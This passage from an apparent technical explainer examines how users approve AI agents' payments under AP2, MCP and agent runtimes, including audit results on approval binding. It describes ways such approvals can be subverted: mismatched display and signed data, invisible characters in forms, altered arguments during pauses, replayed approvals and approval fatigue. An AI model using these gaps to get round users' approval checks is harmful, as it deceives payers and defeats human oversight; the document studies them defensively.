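Either kind of mandate can be closed, authorising one exact purchase, or open, setting conditions that a later purchase must meet. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

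AP2 calls its trusted approval screen the "trusted surface". It must run on ordinary deterministic code and may not hand any of its work to a language model. The protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, because a model controls what it sends. With the user present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent and the merchant put together an order, and the merchant signs a record of it, the checkout.
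2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows their contents to the user, who consents with a fingerprint or similar check.
4. The trusted surface signs the mandates and returns them to the agent.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the bank or wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, who checks that the mandate matches the order before starting the payment.

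Both mandates contain a digest of the signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different order.

The merchant's signature could solve the hard case in which the agent copies €1,480 into both its sentence and the pending call. If Acme signs a checkout for €1,840, the trusted surface can read the total from Acme's own record, which the agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, requires the platform to verify the merchant's signature before showing the checkout to the user. This requirement appears in UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

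An ordinary invoice sent by email has no such signature, so Acme would first have to issue it as a signed checkout. The signature proves only that the order came from Acme, not that Acme charged the right price or that the agent picked the right order. AP2 also began with card payments, and its documentation still lists real-time bank transfers on its roadmap.

### When the user is absent

A user may want an agent to buy something later. AP2's documentation gives the example of buying shoes when the price falls below $100. The user can't approve the exact order because it doesn't exist yet, so the user approves open mandates and the agent closes them.

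| Who signs | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout | The checkout |
| Trusted surface, with the user's consent | Closed mandates for the exact purchase | Open mandates with the user's conditions |
| Agent | Neither mandate | Closed mandates for the exact purchase |

The open mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The merchant and the payment companies check the final purchase against the user's conditions, and they must treat any condition they don't recognise as unmet. A merchant who isn't sure what the user wanted can also ask the user to come back and approve the exact order.

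Before the user leaves, the agent must tell them what it thinks they want it to buy. This can expose a misunderstanding, but the agent writes both this summary and the conditions. If a user asks for shoes under $100 and the agent writes a limit of $1,000, everyone who checks the purchase later will enforce the $1,000 limit. The user can catch the mistake only by reading the conditions on the trusted surface.

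The agent also receives the signed receipts at the end. The bank or wallet receives the payment receipt too and could notify the user directly. If it doesn't, the user may depend on the agent's message to learn what it bought.

### Who controls the trusted surface

The protocol's protection depends on the agent having no access to the trusted surface or its signing key. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, the trusted surface holds a credential from an outside issuer, such as a digital payment card on the user's phone, and signs with it. In the other, the company that provides the agent also runs the trusted surface, as a separate part of its own app, and signs with the company's key. Merchants then trust that the company obtained the user's consent.

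The second arrangement is easier to set up, but its signature shows only that the company vouched for the user's approval. In a dispute over what the user saw, the company would be vouching for its own software.

A sample request in the same document shows how an implementation could go wrong. The agent sends two blocks of data. The first defines the confirmation that the user reads, "USD 150.00" for a pet rabbit, and the second contains the mandates for signing, which give the amount as 15000 cents. A faulty agent could put $150 in the first block and $510 in the second. If the trusted surface displayed the first block and signed the second without comparing them, the user would again be approving the agent's account instead of the real payment. AP2 requires the surface to show the user what the mandates contain, so a correct implementation must build its display from the second block or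 check that the two agree.

Kodathala and colleagues found a smaller mismatch of this kind in AP2's sample code. The software identifies a payee by an internal identifier, but they report that the sample card shows only a name, which the merchant chooses. Two merchants called "Acme" would look the same on the card. The signed mandate would still authorize payment only to the merchant whose identifier it contains, so the flaw is in the sample display, but a developer who copied the card would reproduce it.

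### A cap of €2,000

Suppose the owner lets the agent pay Acme's next bill without asking, as long as it is no more than €2,000. AP2's *Payment Mandate* provides an amount range for this purpose. A payment of amount *a* passes if

*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *M*

where *M* is the maximum and *m* is an optional minimum. Here *M* is €2,000 and the owner has set no minimum. Acme is owed €1,840.

| Amount the agent enters | What went wrong | Result | Effect |
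|---|---|---|---|
| €1,840 | Nothing | Passes | Acme receives the right sum |
| €1,480 | Two swapped digits | Passes | Acme is €360 short |
| €18.40 | A misplaced decimal point | Passes | Acme is €1,821.60 short |
| €1,940 | Acme billed €100 too much | Passes | The owner pays €100 too much |
| €4,840 | A changed first digit | Fails | No payment |
| €184,000 | Cents mistaken for euros | Fails | No payment |

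The cap limits any overpayment to €160, which is valuable protection if someone hijacks the agent. But €1,480 and €1,840 are both within the cap, so the owner can't use it to tell which figure is right. It also doesn't protect against underpayment.

A minimum of €1,800 would stop both underpayments in the table. An open mandate in AP2 can also fix the exact amount, which the final payment must then match. But the owner has to know the approximate invoice amount to set a useful minimum, and the exact amount to fix the payment, so they must already have done the check that the agent's sentence was supposed to replace.

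The cap applies to each payment separately. If the mandate allows twelve monthly payments of up to €2,000, the agent can spend €24,000. AP2 therefore also has a budget for repeated payments. A new payment passes only if

*a* + *S* ≤ *B*

where *S* is the sum of the earlier payments under the mandate and *B* is the budget. With a budget of €2,000, the agent could pay €1,840 once, but a second attempt after a time-out would bring the total to €3,680 and fail. The budget can also get in the way of a correction. If the agent had first paid €1,480, it could still send the missing €360, but not the full €1,840.

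A budget works only if someone keeps track of the running total, *S*. In the AP2 code that Kodathala and colleagues examined, the developer has to store this total and supply it for each check. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget both pass, even if together they exceed it. In their review of how systems authorise agents, Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of many actions, such as budgets, as one of the two main unresolved gaps, along with enforcement while an agent is running.

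To prevent double spending, AP2 also forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the first attempt. This rule works only if the agent obeys it, so a bank or merchant that wants protection from a faulty agent needs its own record of used mandates.

The protocol's documentation could also lead to a decimal error. It defines the limits of an amount range as whole numbers of cents, but its short example sets a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't state a unit for budgets, and its example is 1000.00. A developer might enter 200000 for a budget of €2,000, and another company's software might read it as €200,000. If the developer entered 2000 and the software read it as cents, it would allow only €20 and refuse any larger payment. Somebody would soon notice the second mistake, but the first could go undetected until an agent overspent.

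### The card networks' own schemes

The large card networks are building similar systems. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard's Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent. According to the paper, all four attest who the agent is and that the user has authorised it. That would help a merchant reject an impostor, but it wouldn't reveal that a genuine agent had misread an invoice.

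American Express published its framework, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the system first records the customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the customer approves them. It then creates an identifier and a token that represent those limits. The agent can use the token to obtain a payment credential that replaces the real card number, and American Express can later compare the purchase with what the customer approved. The company receives the instructions before the agent buys anything, so it can refuse a purchase that breaks them. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), no live service uses the framework yet.

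A shared record could solve the problem of budgets that nobody tracks. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, has released a draft framework for purchases by agents. It proposes "Intent Services", where merchants, banks and networks could register, look up and update a customer's instructions. EMVCo lists recurring purchases and cumulative budgets as cases that may need this. The draft was open for consultation until September 30, 2026, and may lead to a specification.

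These schemes concentrate on whether the agent reports the customer's wishes correctly to the merchant, but the agent also has to report the merchant's offer correctly to the customer. In Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, Lee Campbell, who leads Android's identity and authentication work at Google, points out that customers may complete a purchase without ever loading the merchant's service, which makes it hard for the merchant to ensure that the agent describes the offer and its conditions accurately. For example, a ticket seller might sign a checkout that includes "no refunds", but if the approval screen shows only the price, the customer could buy the ticket without learning of the condition.

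### Who bears the loss

The main test in payment law is whether the payer authorised a payment, not whether the payer's reasons for it were correct. Under Articles 64 and 73 of the EU's Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the payer's bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment. An owner who approves €1,480 to Acme on the bank's own screen has consented to that transfer, even though the agent supplied the wrong figure.

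The owner would probably also have a weak claim if the agent said €1,480 but the bank's screen showed €1,840, because the owner approved the true amount on the screen. In Beauchamp and Faden's terms, the bank has an effective approval, whether or not the owner gave an autonomous authorisation. The case is less clear when the agent pays without asking, as with Fowler's eggs, because the bank and the customer could disagree about whether giving an agent a saved card or a login amounts to consent.

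In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, so it wouldn't cover the account of the owner's firm. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The rule fits a relative who borrows a bank card better than a software agent, and it is uncertain how a court would apply it to an agent. A consumer who personally approved the transfer would have an even weaker case for calling it unauthorised.

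The size of the loss also depends on the kind of error. If the owner underpays Acme, the €360 is still in the owner's account, and the owner may only have to pay a late fee and make an awkward phone call. A transfer to a criminal's account is much worse, because the owner still owes Acme €1,840. The payment rules deal with banks and their customers, so a claim against the company that made the agent would depend on its contract with the owner and on general law.

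AP2 doesn't settle who pays either. Its mandates and receipts provide evidence, but its documentation leaves liability rules to payment networks. The evidence could count against the owner, since a signed mandate for €1,480 is good proof that the owner approved that amount. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that authorisation and performance are separate questions, because an agent can have valid permission, pay an honest merchant, receive exactly what it ordered and still have ordered the wrong thing. They propose a new clearing system to decide such cases from evidence. They work for a company that is developing the system, but the distinction between authorisation and performance doesn't depend on it.

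The purchase protection that American Express has announced would be an exception, since it is meant to cover errors by agents. The conditions that ABC Money reports are fairly strict:

- The customer must have authorised a registered agent.
- The agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.
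- The company may refuse a claim if the instructions were subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" product.

American Express has not yet published the full terms. If they follow these conditions, an approved instruction to buy from one merchant for at most €2,000 would help the customer show that a €4,840 purchase was an error, because it exceeds the limit. A wrong payment of €1,480 would stay within the instruction, so the customer might find it hard to show that the agent had made an error. Vague instructions make an agent more convenient to use, but they also make this kind of error harder to prove.

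### Ways around the agent's wording in the Model Context Protocol

Mandates cover purchases, but an agent can also misreport a list of files or the result of a backup. The Model Context Protocol gives developers several ways to show users information from a tool without the agent rewriting it. These methods differ in who writes the text and who renders the interface.

| Route | Who supplies the content | Who draws the screen | Main weakness |
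|---|---|---|---|
| Structured result | The tool's server | The client | The client may never display it |
| Interface from the server | The server | The server, inside the client | The user has to trust the server |
| Form | The server | The client | The request may not match the action |
| Separate web page | The server or another website | That website | The user has to recognise the right site |

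With a structured result, the server returns data in named fields, such as the invoice's amount and date. The client's code can copy these fields onto the approval screen while the model reads the same data. This is probably the simplest way to add the invoice record to an approval request, but the developer has to build the display.

MCP Apps, the extension for interactive pages, suits complicated records, because the service that designs the page knows which details matter.

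A server can also send the user a question, which the protocol calls elicitation. In form mode, the client displays the server's message with fields or buttons and returns the user's answer to the server. The accounting service could send "Pay invoice of €1,840 to Acme?" and the agent could not swap the digits in the amount.

Kodathala and colleagues found that form mode leaves several gaps. The protocol's Python software kit passes the server's message to the client unchanged. This preserves the €1,840, but it also lets through invisible characters that can push a harmful detail off the screen, and text that imitates the client's trusted labels. Nothing ties the request to what the server does after the user answers. Two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, produced identical requests, and the server carried out both after the user accepted. A form would therefore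 solve the copying problem if the accounting service is honest, but a dishonest server could show the user one payment and make another.

For sensitive matters, the protocol directs servers to use URL mode instead, in which the user opens a link to a separate web page. What the user sees and enters there bypasses the client. A bank could use this mode to show its own payment page, with dynamic linking, while the agent waits for the outcome. The user still has to check that the page belongs to the bank, since a hostile server could link to a copy.

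All these routes protect the information only on its way from the server to the user, so they can't correct an agent that requests the wrong invoice.

### What agent frameworks do after approval

Developers usually get the approval step from a runtime, a software library that runs the agent, pauses it for approval and resumes it afterwards. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes in 2026 and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one partly passed and four failed.

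| Approval mechanism | Binding | What happens to the approved call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejects a resumed call whose arguments have changed |
| AutoGen's approval for code | Pass | It runs exactly the code that the approver saw |
| Model Context Protocol's Python kit | Pass | The arguments stay on the server during the pause |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejects mismatched confirmations, but someone who can edit its stored sessions can change the call |
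| LangGraph | Fail | It runs whatever arguments are in its saved state when the run resumes |
| Agno | Fail | It also runs the arguments it finds in its saved state |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI's check before a tool call | Fail | A later piece of code can change arguments that an earlier one approved |

In the failing mechanisms, another program could change the saved amount during the pause, so the owner could approve €1,840 and the runtime could then pay €4,840. Changing the amount requires access to the paused run or, with CrewAI, a second piece of code that alters the call, so an outsider can't do it from the chat window alone. Kodathala and colleagues consider the CrewAI gap minor.

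The Model Context Protocol's kit passed the audit despite the gaps in its forms because the audit tested whether someone could alter the arguments during the pause. The kit prevents that by leaving the arguments on the server, but it doesn't check that the server's question described them truthfully.

A runtime can also carry out an approved action twice. In five of the runtimes, a used approval worked again after someone restored an earlier saved state. This could happen without an attacker. If a server crashes after paying Acme and a technician restores the state from a minute earlier, the agent may pay another €1,840 under the same approval. The approval steps in CrewAI and AutoGen avoid this by asking for approval on every call.

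The researchers were able to test seven mechanisms for repeated requests, and none limited how many approval requests an agent could raise. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 open requests. Anthropic's testers showed signs of approval fatigue, so a developer shouldn't assume that the twentieth request will get as much attention as the first.

The researchers judged from documentation and code, not from tests, that no runtime produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes typically store the approval as "true" or a similar mark, without a signature. If the owner and the software company later disagree about whether the owner approved €1,480 or €1,840, the company's database may contain only its own record that someone pressed "yes". AP2, by contrast, requires signatures on both the order and the approval.

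The runtimes also leave most of the approval screen to the developer. Those that handle structured arguments provide the pending call as data, and the developer decides whether the user sees the payee and amount or only two buttons. Only OpenClaw, an open-source agent, came with an approval card that reveals invisible characters and limits text length.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit already has a better mechanism. Kodathala and colleagues tested it separately and rated it the strongest of the designs by other developers. It computes a digest of the whole action, refuses to run anything that differs from what was approved, and accepts each approval only once. It opened 50 requests at the same time without enforcing a limit, which Microsoft leaves to the surrounding software.

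The audit covers the approval features as their makers document them, so a particular product may do better or worse. The researchers did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, three widely used coding agents. Results can change with a new release. Agno's version 3.0.10 ran an approved call again when someone resubmitted it, while version 3.1.3 ran it only once, but both let a changed call through. A developer who relies on a runtime's approval step should therefore test the installed version by changing an amount during the pause and checking which amount the software pays.
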